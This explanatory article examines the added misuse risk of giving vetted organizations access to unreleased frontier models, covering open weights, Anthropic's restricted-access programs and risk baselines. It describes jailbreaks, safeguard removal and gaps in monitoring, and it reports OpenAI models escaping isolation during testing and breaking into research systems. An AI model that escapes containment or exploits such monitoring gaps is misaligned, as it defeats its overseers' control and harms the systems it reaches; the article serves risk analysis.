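# The marginal misuse risk of giving vetted outside organizations access to unreleased frontier AI models

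## What is marginal misuse risk, and where did the idea come from?

Marginal misuse risk is the risk of misuse that a decision adds to the risk that would exist without it. It comes up whenever an AI developer decides who may use a new model. Suppose a company has trained a model so good at finding security holes in software that the company judges it too dangerous for the public. The company is considering giving fifty other firms access so that they can find and fix the holes in their own products. In a similar real case, roughly 50 partners of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

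How much danger does such a loan create? It is tempting to look at the worst thing the model could do and charge all of it to the loan. That overcounts, for two reasons. Criminals already have other tools, including AI models that anyone can use, so some of the attacks would happen anyway. And the developer has already built the model, so a thief or a dishonest employee might get at it even if the company lends it to nobody. The loan is responsible only for what comes on top of this. With invented numbers: if the chance of some serious attack over the next year is 5 percent without the loan and 5.2 percent with it, the loan adds 0.2 percentage points, however alarming the 5 may be. (Severity matters as well as probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, defines risk as the combination of the two.)

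The baseline is the situation in which the outside organization does not have access to the model. It is hard to choose, and developers disagree about which one to use. A related term, uplift, means how much more a given actor can do with a model than with the best alternative they already have. Researchers measure it by giving the model to one group but not to a control group, and they treat the difference in performance as the model's contribution. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a March 2026 trial in which novices attempted biosecurity knowledge tasks, some with several leading language models and the rest with ordinary internet search.

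Uplift is how much a model would help someone who had access to it. Marginal risk also depends on how likely that person is to get access, and on what defenses they would then face. A model might give a criminal gang enormous uplift, and the loan might still add almost no marginal risk, because the gang has no way of reaching the model through any of the fifty firms.

Public models normally come with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and rules about accounts. A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, often just a cleverly worded prompt. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests to the model. An open-weight model is one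 whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Modifying usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can remove the safeguards.

### The argument over open weights

The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through a debate over whether developers should publish model weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) traces the debate to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a set of four language models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. OpenAI feared the models would be used to mass-produce disinformation, so it released them over nine months, from smallest to largest. It found no evidence of misuse during that time.

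The next episode, Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, went worse. The company published the weights of the model, which turns text into images, with built-in filters against pornography. Users who had the weights bypassed the filters, and sexual images of real people, made without their consent, spread across the internet. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial license. The weights leaked almost immediately, and two US senators complained in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The LLaMA release is the episode closest to the fifty-company case, because Meta was trying a loose form of vetted access. The attempt failed because every approved researcher received a file that could be copied.

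By 2023, a number of papers were warning that open models would help people carry out scams, cyberattacks or even biological attacks. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in the Stanford policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, objected that these warnings didn't show the marginal risk, meaning how much risk open models add compared with closed models or older technology such as search engines. Some of the studies had shown language models giving out dangerous facts about pathogens, but the same facts were in Wikipedia and in publications of the US National Academies. A language model can write a convincing phishing email, but the malware that comes with the email does the damage. Bommasani and colleagues judged the evidence of marginal risk to be quite limited for most kinds of misuse.

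Two months later, much the same group, now with 25 authors, developed the objection into a method. Several worked at organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Those affiliations are relevant to their conclusions, though an opponent of open release could use the method just as well.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They applied the full method to two examples: attackers who use open models to find software vulnerabilities automatically, and people who use them to make sexual images of others without consent.

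An analyst first identifies the threat by naming the kind of misuse, who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. "Cybersecurity risk" is too broad, because writing malware and finding vulnerabilities are different activities, and a lone hacker works differently from a state agency.

The second step is to identify the existing risk, meaning the harm that occurs without open models. Attackers have long had fuzzers (programs that feed other software odd inputs until it breaks) and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. People have made fake sexual images since at least the days of Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them using cruder technology.

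Existing defenses come third. Software companies pay outsiders who report bugs, layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose the whole system, and run the same detection tools as attackers. Defenses against faked images are weaker. Social media platforms can take down known images, and a nonprofit coordinates those takedowns, but the software for making new ones runs on ordinary consumer devices.

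The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. For vulnerability detection, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. For images, there was plenty of evidence. People can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, making more images takes no skill. This step also allows other baselines. An analyst can compare open release with a more restricted release, but must then examine how well the restricted version's protections work rather than assume that a closed model is safe. This flexibility makes the method usable for a case in which fifty vetted firms get access to an unreleased model.

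Step five is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, since defenses will change over time. Google's security team had already used language models to extend the coverage of one of its fuzzing tools. But the image models can run on a phone, so nobody can take them back, and the realistic targets for defense are the people and sites that distribute specially tailored versions.

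Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis of vulnerability detection assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, that they would spend money on using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense.

The verdict was that open models added little risk in vulnerability detection and a considerable amount in faked images. The first half of that is now old. It dates from February 2024, when the paper's illustration was ChatGPT and Llama 2 each spotting a flaw in a short piece of code. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. That puts the assumptions in step six under strain, and so the analysis needs doing again. (Lending such a model to defenders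 first can itself be seen as an attempt to keep one of the assumptions true.)

### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then took seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and marked whether each of the six steps was clear, partial or missing. Six of the studies were incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They showed that photorealistic material of this kind was rare to begin with (under 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums they analyzed), linked most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, and reviewed the available defenses and their weaknesses.

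Four of the studies, those on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered nothing for the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk. For instance, Gopal and colleagues asked in 2023 whether publishing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic pathogens. They described the threat clearly, but they did not compare the models with what a person could find online or examine whether someone could get the same help by jailbreaking a closed model.

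An incomplete study leaves the marginal risk unmeasured but does not show that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that a gap in a study did not make its analysis wrong. They also looked at only one study per kind of misuse, so the score of six out of seven comes from a small sample. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

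The method has acknowledged limits that matter a good deal for the fifty firms. It is not a complete procedure for deciding whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not count what is lost by withholding a model. The benefit is the whole reason for giving the firms access. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The fifth step counts part of this benefit, since software with fewer flaws is harder to attack, but the analysis leaves out the rest. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that a fully closed model may reduce misuse but can also leave the defensive gains narrow and dependent on one vendor's private choices about who gets help.

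The method also covers only the kinds of misuse that people have already thought of. It cannot make groups such as model developers and social media platforms act together, even when it shows that they should. Critics later added that many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one, a worry that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares to slowly boiling a frog.

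### The US government's version

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the work and received 332 public comments. Many commenters, from Meta and Microsoft to civil-society groups, urged it to focus on marginal risk. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) took that approach.

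NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or small AI models. The risk also had to come from future releases, beyond that posed by open models already in circulation, because no policy can recall those models. The agency also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, a warning that applies equally to restricted access.

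Very little evidence could meet all three conditions. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof of danger tends to come too late to prevent the release. NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions on open weights but didn't permanently rule them out either. It recommended that the government monitor, among other things, how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. A developer deciding whether to give an outside organization access to an unreleased model has an advantage here, because it can test the model before anyone outside uses it.

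The idea has since spread beyond open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to the deployment or release of any model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many frontier developers now rely on the idea, each with its own baseline. The paper compares it to a rule in European transport regulation that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

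### Which properties survive a restriction to vetted organizations

Whether this reasoning applies to sharing an unreleased model with vetted organizations depends on what made open release worrying. Kapoor and colleagues identified five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customizability, the ability to run the model on one's own machines, no way to rescind access, and weak monitoring. How many of these remain when only vetted organizations get access depends mostly on whether they use the model on the developer's servers or receive the weights.

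| Property of open models | Vetted organization uses the developer's servers | Vetted organization receives the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Broader access | Fails: only chosen organizations get in | Fails, unless a copy leaks |
| Customizability | Partly holds: depends on what the developer permits | Holds |
| Local use | Fails | Holds |
| No way to rescind access | Fails for the model, holds for its past output | Holds in practice: the developer cannot be sure that every copy is gone |
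| Weak monitoring | Partly holds: requests are visible, but their purpose may not be | Holds |

The middle column contrasts most sharply with open release. The developer can close an account the day it suspects misuse, but it cannot take back what the model has already produced. A working method for breaking into a widely used program remains dangerous after the account is closed.

Customizability also remains, because some developers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this fine-tuning can override safeguards too. If the developer gives an outside organization access to a version with fewer safeguards, the organization has fewer left to override.

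Monitoring is the least reassuring item on the list. The developer can read the requests, but Kapoor and colleagues noted that asking a model to find vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse, so someone has to tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. This is harder with security firms because they routinely look for ways to break into software, and a dishonest employee's requests might look much like everyone else's.

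A single model can move from one arrangement to another. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its servers, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. All five properties applied once the weights were public.

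Sharing the weights, as in the right-hand column, is much closer to open release. NTIA mentions giving weights to vetted researchers as one form of structured access, and there may be good scientific reasons to do it. But four of the five properties then hold from the first day, and the fifth, broad access, is prevented only if every recipient keeps the file secure. Meta originally released LLaMA this way, though with far lighter checks, and the leak made the weights broadly available.

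## What do vetted organizations receive that the public does not?

The fifty or so organizations in Anthropic's program send requests to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's servers or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They did not receive the model's weights, which could leak as LLaMA's did. Their advantage over an ordinary customer depends on which of three quite different things the developer provides.

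Sometimes the developer gives a vetted organization access to a model that has no public version, and the organization gains whatever that model can do that models already on sale cannot. Sometimes the developer lifts some safeguards for the organization on a model the public can already use, and the organization gains only the answers those safeguards would have blocked. Sometimes the developer shares a model shortly before its launch, which gives the organization a head start of perhaps a few weeks. Anthropic has done all three since April 2026.

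### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public but would give access to organizations that could use it to secure important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners. Seven are large technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), two are security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), and the other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

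The terms allow only defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and carry out penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a system. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost did little to limit heavy use. Penetration testers need working attacks, so restricting partners to defensive work hardly restricts what the model can do for them.

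Anthropic's main technical control was monitoring. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes the use of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it works, to detect three categories of request. The first is prohibited use, such as developing computer worms, where Anthropic expects innocent requests to be very rare. The second is high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, code that uses a flaw to attack a system. The third is ordinary dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities, which defenders do all the time.

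For public models with strong hacking skills, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual use. For Glasswing partners, the classifiers blocked nothing, so a partner could still get an answer even if a probe flagged its request.

The argument for not blocking exploit writing is good. A security team often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will treat it as urgent, so a filter that stopped exploit writing would stop much of the work Anthropic wanted done. The argument for not blocking worms is weaker. If innocent requests for worms are as rare as Anthropic expects, blocking all worm requests would have hindered the partners' work very little. Anthropic said it blocked nothing because the release was so limited and targeted, which amounts to relying on the choice of partners.

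Monitoring without blocking cannot prevent the first misuse, but it can help Anthropic notice a pattern and cut off the account if someone reviews the flags in time. The system card's section on cyber safeguards mentions "rapid response" but does not explain who reviews a flag, how quickly, or what happens to the partner afterwards.

The probes also monitor only conversations with the model. Anthropic reported that within the first weeks, members were sharing information with one another and working with third parties to sort the findings by urgency. This is normal in security and probably unavoidable with thousands of findings, but it means that people outside the partner organizations may handle unpatched flaws without ever using the model.

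Anthropic could also decide for itself whom to admit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. By June 2 it had opened the program to 150 more organizations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access.

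### One model, two sets of safeguards

A week later Anthropic released the next model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair confirms that they have the same weights. They differ in the classifiers around the model.

Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model trained to recognize harmful exchanges. The results from the probe and the model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. In the Claude apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's launch announcement described this switch as automatic, but according to the system card, developers who use the standard programming interface get a refusal by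 default and must set up the switch themselves.

The announcement lists three areas that trigger the classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). The system card lists a fourth, the development of frontier AI models.

In ordinary testing, the cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. They flagged a run after 27 turns on average, and runs could last 300 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That holds as long as nobody gets past the classifiers, and Anthropic describes getting past them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

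A vetted organization therefore gains nothing for most work. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never triggered the switch, and Anthropic rates Fable's performance in those sessions as effectively the same as Mythos's. The gain is the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the requests that Fable would have passed down. Mythos Preview's partners, by contrast, gained a more capable model for every request within the permitted uses.

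Permissions for Mythos 5 vary by organization. Glasswing partners got the model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers the same model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. Neither group would therefore have unrestricted use of the model in the other's field.

Lifting the classifiers also does not undo the model's training. For some of its tests, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, but Mythos is not that version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of both models, reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as the public models Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

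Anthropic restored both models after a suspension in June 2026 and has since narrowed the difference between them. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for software vulnerabilities, the task Anthropic had used to introduce Glasswing about five months earlier. This removed one of the vetted group's main advantages. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing or scanning compiled programs still trigger a switch to an Opus model.

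The gap has probably widened on the tasks that remain restricted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cyber requests to the current public version still go to Opus 4.8 in most Claude apps, while the vetted group has moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Members of the public can choose the newer Opus 5.5 directly, but it also has cyber safeguards. Without them, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2. Permission to use Opus 5.5 with fewer safeguards can therefore be more useful than access to an older Mythos model.

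### Retention

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days, for public and vetted customers alike. It did this to detect attacks that can't be recognized from a single request, such as one split across many conversations. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person read it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business customers that the policy combined safety monitoring with "potential government visibility".

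Anthropic loosened the policy after customers objected. Eligible companies can now use Fable with zero data retention until a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. Under that system, the data will stay in the customer's own cloud storage, where automated monitoring will run on it, and the customer will by default do any human review. This protects trade secrets, but it also means the customer would be reviewing its own employees if they came under suspicion.

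### The terms for Mythos 5.2

The latest restricted version came out on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, with one model under two names. Anthropic picked the original Glasswing partners, but organizations now apply through separate programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

In the summer, the Cyber Verification Program still offered reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the program into three tiers, whose terms appear in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

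Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Companies can apply, as can individuals such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. Individuals need a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their work, and may also need to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Access is much broader than in April, when partners were hand-picked. An identity check makes it easier to hold someone responsible later, but it reveals little about what they intend to do.

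Red Team Access allows exploit development and authorized attacks. Only organizations qualify, and each can have at most 75 users. A testing firm can prove itself with a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public register of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.

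Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers. It allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain which activities the Red Team tier blocks. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier and do not need new approval for current models.

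Higher access tiers have stricter security requirements. For Defense Access, an organization must use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and must replace its API keys (the codes programs use to log in) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, and the organization must stop using long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Organizations attest to these controls when they apply for access. An attestation can be wrong if a company doesn't know the state of its own laptops, and Anthropic does not describe any inspection in the program's terms.

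Anthropic also no longer relies on monitoring alone. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices. The safeguards loosen from tier to tier, but Anthropic warns approved users that classifiers may still block legitimate work. Keeping some blocking in place seems sensible when Anthropic is admitting more people with less thorough checks. Glasswing's members keep their old terms for the models they were already using, so both approaches are now in use.

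Anthropic may reject an organization that passes the identity check. In an October version of the program's rules, Anthropic said that it considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since these might repurpose the capabilities. Government red teams can still apply for Red Team Access themselves.

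Approval normally covers only work on the organization's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to serve clients, and under a managed service the clients receive finished reports or patches without prompting the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model, through which a single approved firm could pass its access to thousands of customers Anthropic had never checked. Anthropic follows a similar approach in Claude Security, its own code-scanning product, which runs on Mythos 5.1 and suggests patches for people to review.

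Participants must accept data retention unless they already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos. Organizations with an exemption can use the whole cyber program with zero retention, as long as the work is internal. They can therefore have reduced safeguards while Anthropic has no stored conversations to examine if something goes wrong. By default, the program also requires human review of automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this review, so for now only customers with an exemption can use the program there.

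Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal. An organization that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic can withdraw access over misuse only if it sees the misuse, and zero retention makes that harder.

Much less is public about biology. Anthropic's first plan, in June, was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers. By the time of Mythos 5.1, it was instead offering researchers safeguards designed for professional research, and had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government. Ordinary Fable users who ask about life sciences research still get an answer from an Opus model. When it announced the program,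 Anthropic did not specify security requirements, a limit on users, or which dangerous requests the adjusted safeguards still block. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the biology controls are stricter than the cyber ones.

### Previews and government access

Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic gave it to some customers to test. One of them, the payments company Stripe, reported that the model had finished a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. The extra risk from such a preview ends at launch, when everyone else can use the model, except for the risk from any harmful output that somebody has kept. Its size depends on whether the early version had the public version's safeguards. If the classifiers were missing, early customers had something close to Mythos 5 during the preview. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say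 whether the early version had these safeguards, how long the preview lasted, or what terms the customers accepted.

Governments get previews so they can test the models. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it to outside testers, including government organizations. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5 and the safeguards on Fable 5. Some external testers receive versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a preview for testing can be less restricted than anything a commercial partner gets.

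Forrester lists the US government among the recipients of Mythos 5. The government also helps decide who else gets access, through the Specialized Access reviews and its work with Anthropic on admitting foreign organizations. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organizations. Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5 mentions working with the government but does not name the agencies involved or describe the terms on which they use the model.

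### OpenAI

OpenAI also chose selective access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI already had a trusted-access program, while Anthropic's broader one was still pending. The article focused mainly on competition, because a security firm's success now depends partly on whether an AI company gives it access. By November OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic's benchmark comparison uses instead of the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity test. Google, which develops competing models and hosts Claude on its cloud, receives access through Glasswing as a launch partner.

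| Program | What it adds to the public version | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing with Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The whole model, which has no public version | Anthropic picks partners; defensive use only; probes monitor but do not block |
| Glasswing with Mythos 5, June 2026 | Full-strength answers to cyber requests that Fable 5 blocks or sends to Opus 4.8 | Anthropic picks partners; 30-day retention; biology safeguards stay on |
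| Cyber Verification Program: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, validation of vulnerabilities | Identity check; multi-factor login; retention unless exempt; Anthropic can withdraw access |
| Cyber Verification Program: Red Team Access | Exploit development and authorized attacks | As for Defense Access, plus proof of professional work, background checks and a 75-user limit |
| Cyber Verification Program: Specialized Access | Attack testing of critical infrastructure | As for Red Team Access, plus US government involvement in reviews, managed devices and a 25-user limit |
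| Life Sciences Verification Program | Research biology help that Fable sends to an Opus model | Enrollment in partnership with the US government; adjusted biology safeguards; all other safeguards stay on |
| Early customer preview of Fable 5 | Use of the model before launch | Anthropic has not set out the terms in its launch announcement |
| OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity | OpenAI's most advanced cyber capabilities | OpenAI selects the defenders |

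## Added risk compared with what?

The risk added by giving an outside organization access to an unreleased model can only be assessed against a stated baseline. In the Red Team tier of Anthropic's program, up to 75 employees of a security firm can use Mythos 5.2 to write working attacks on software. That is an extraordinary gain compared with a world without AI, but it may be a rather small one compared with what a patient criminal might get out of a jailbroken public model.

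People who argue about restricted access measure the added risk against at least five baselines: a world with no AI, the best open-weight model, the best public version with its known jailbreaks, the developer's own staff, and the models that rivals will release within months. A simple calculation helps show how each one changes the estimate.

### The calculation

The expected harm that a grant of access adds is the product of three quantities:

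added expected harm = p × (s₁ − s₀) × H

Here p is the chance that a hostile actor gains the access, for example through a stolen account. The actor's attack would succeed with probability s₁ using the restricted model and s₀ using the best alternative, so s₁ − s₀ is the uplift. H is the harm a successful attack would do. The estimate covers only the capability lead, which is the time before the public can get a comparable capability from any developer, because after that the actor no longer needs the firm.

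As an example with invented numbers, suppose one organization's access has a 0.5 percent chance of reaching a criminal group over six months. The access would raise the group's chance of carrying out a certain attack from 10 percent to 16 percent, and the attack would cost its victims $500 million. The added expected harm is then 0.005 × 0.06 × $500 million, or $150,000 per organization.

The $150,000 is an average. In 9,997 cases out of 10,000 the access makes no difference, and in the other three an attack that causes $500 million in harm succeeds because of it. The average is useful for deciding which security measures to buy. If a measure costs $20,000 per organization and halves the chance of a leak, it is worth buying because it reduces expected harm by $75,000.

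If the restricted model gives the group no uplift, because the group could carry out the same attack just as well with tools it already has, the chance of success is 10 percent either way. The added harm is then zero, even if the vetting doesn't work and the access is certain to leak.

The added harm can be smaller or larger if the group is more skilled. Such a group might have succeeded 60 percent of the time without the model and 63 percent with it, which halves the added harm to $75,000. But the same group might also attack a target that it would previously have left alone. If that attack would do $10 billion of damage, and the model raises the chance of success from 1 percent to 6 percent, the added harm is $2.5 million. That is almost 17 times as much as in the original example, even though the uplift of 5 points is slightly smaller.

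Doubling any term doubles the added risk. In practice, the uplift determines whether there is any added risk, and the harm has the most effect on its size because harm can vary by a factor of thousands. Vetting mostly affects p.

The uplift also depends on who the attacker is, and developers don't agree about that. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. For cyberattacks, Amazon describes a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Magic, a smaller AI company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend. Microsoft's descriptions range from low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe an attacker. Two companies could therefore test the same model and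 correctly report very different uplift because they assumed different attackers.

The formula assumes one hostile actor and one attack, although a criminal could reuse or sell a method for breaking into a popular program. It also leaves out the attacks that the firm's work prevents.

### A world with no AI

The grant looks most dangerous under this baseline, which many uplift trials use. In the March 2026 biosecurity trial, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. But that is the total gain from several years of progress in language models, and the public already has most of it. Attributing all of it to one vetted firm's access would overstate the risk the grant adds.

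The comparison does have the advantage of staying fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses something close to it. A model crosses the policy's danger threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Those models were far weaker than today's, and the date does not change when a developer releases a new model.

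### The best open-weight model

One baseline is what a hostile actor could do with a downloaded open-weight model. An analyst using this baseline counts only the risk that access to the unreleased model would add. Open-weight models are a dependable alternative for criminals because they can keep a downloaded copy whatever the developer later decides.

The added risk should be measured against an open model with its safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need to know how to remove them, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so the same download may be a good alternative for an organized gang and useless to somebody with a laptop.

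*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models lag closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch later put the lag at between six months and a year. An average like this can mislead because the lag differs so much between skills. In August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on OpenAI's test of hands-on biology knowledge and troubleshooting. On that test, privileged access to the closed model would have given a biologist almost no advantage over anyone who downloaded the open one. The gap in hacking ability may be quite different and needs to be measured separately.

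### The best public version, jailbreaks included

The obvious comparison for Mythos 5 is Fable 5. A hostile actor without access to Mythos 5 could still use whatever help Fable 5 gives when asked normally, plus whatever a jailbreak could get out of it. Mythos Preview had no public version, so it would have to be compared with older or rival models.

Anthropic used a version of this reasoning in May 2025, when it relaxed a security rule meant to prevent the theft of models that could help people make biological weapons. It argued that the scenario it feared involved many people using a model without its safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) was more likely to cause this than theft was.

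The comparison depends heavily on which jailbreaks count. A criminal can't use a jailbreak that the developer has already fixed, or one that a researcher reported privately and the criminal has never heard of. Even a working jailbreak may produce worse answers or get the user's account closed, so it isn't equivalent to having the restricted version.

With this baseline, vetted access also appears to add less risk when the public version has weaker safeguards, because a hostile actor then has a better alternative. A developer could therefore lower its estimate of the added risk by safeguarding the public version poorly. This doesn't make the subtraction wrong, but it is a reason to report the total risk alongside the added risk.

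### The developer's own staff

Some of the developer's employees can already use the restricted model. In the same May 2025 change, Anthropic said that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the level of risk. The same reasoning could also apply to outsiders. If 1,500 employees can use the model (again an invented number), adding a firm with 75 users increases the number of people with access by only 5 percent, and those users don't have the weights. Anthropic's October 2024 rules already grouped the two together, requiring access controls and monitoring for both internal use and "sufficiently trusted users" instead of the intensive testing required for general release.

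This is a reasonable comparison of sizes, but it hardly reduces the added risk. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the criminal group will get the model from the developer anyway. The firm's access matters only in the other 98 percent of cases, so the $150,000 falls to $147,000. The firm's contribution would be negligible only if the developer were so insecure that the group was nearly certain to get the model anyway.

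The argument about numbers also depends on the kind of misuse. It makes sense if the danger comes from many people having an unguarded model, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, where one capable thief could do great damage.

A model can also pose a risk while only its developer has access to it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test of the company's own models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. No vetted outsider was involved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This was a loss of control rather than misuse by a person, but it shows that the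 background risk can be substantial, which would be a poor reason to accept additional risk.

Anthropic treats insiders as a more serious threat at higher levels of capability. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products.

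### What rivals will release within months

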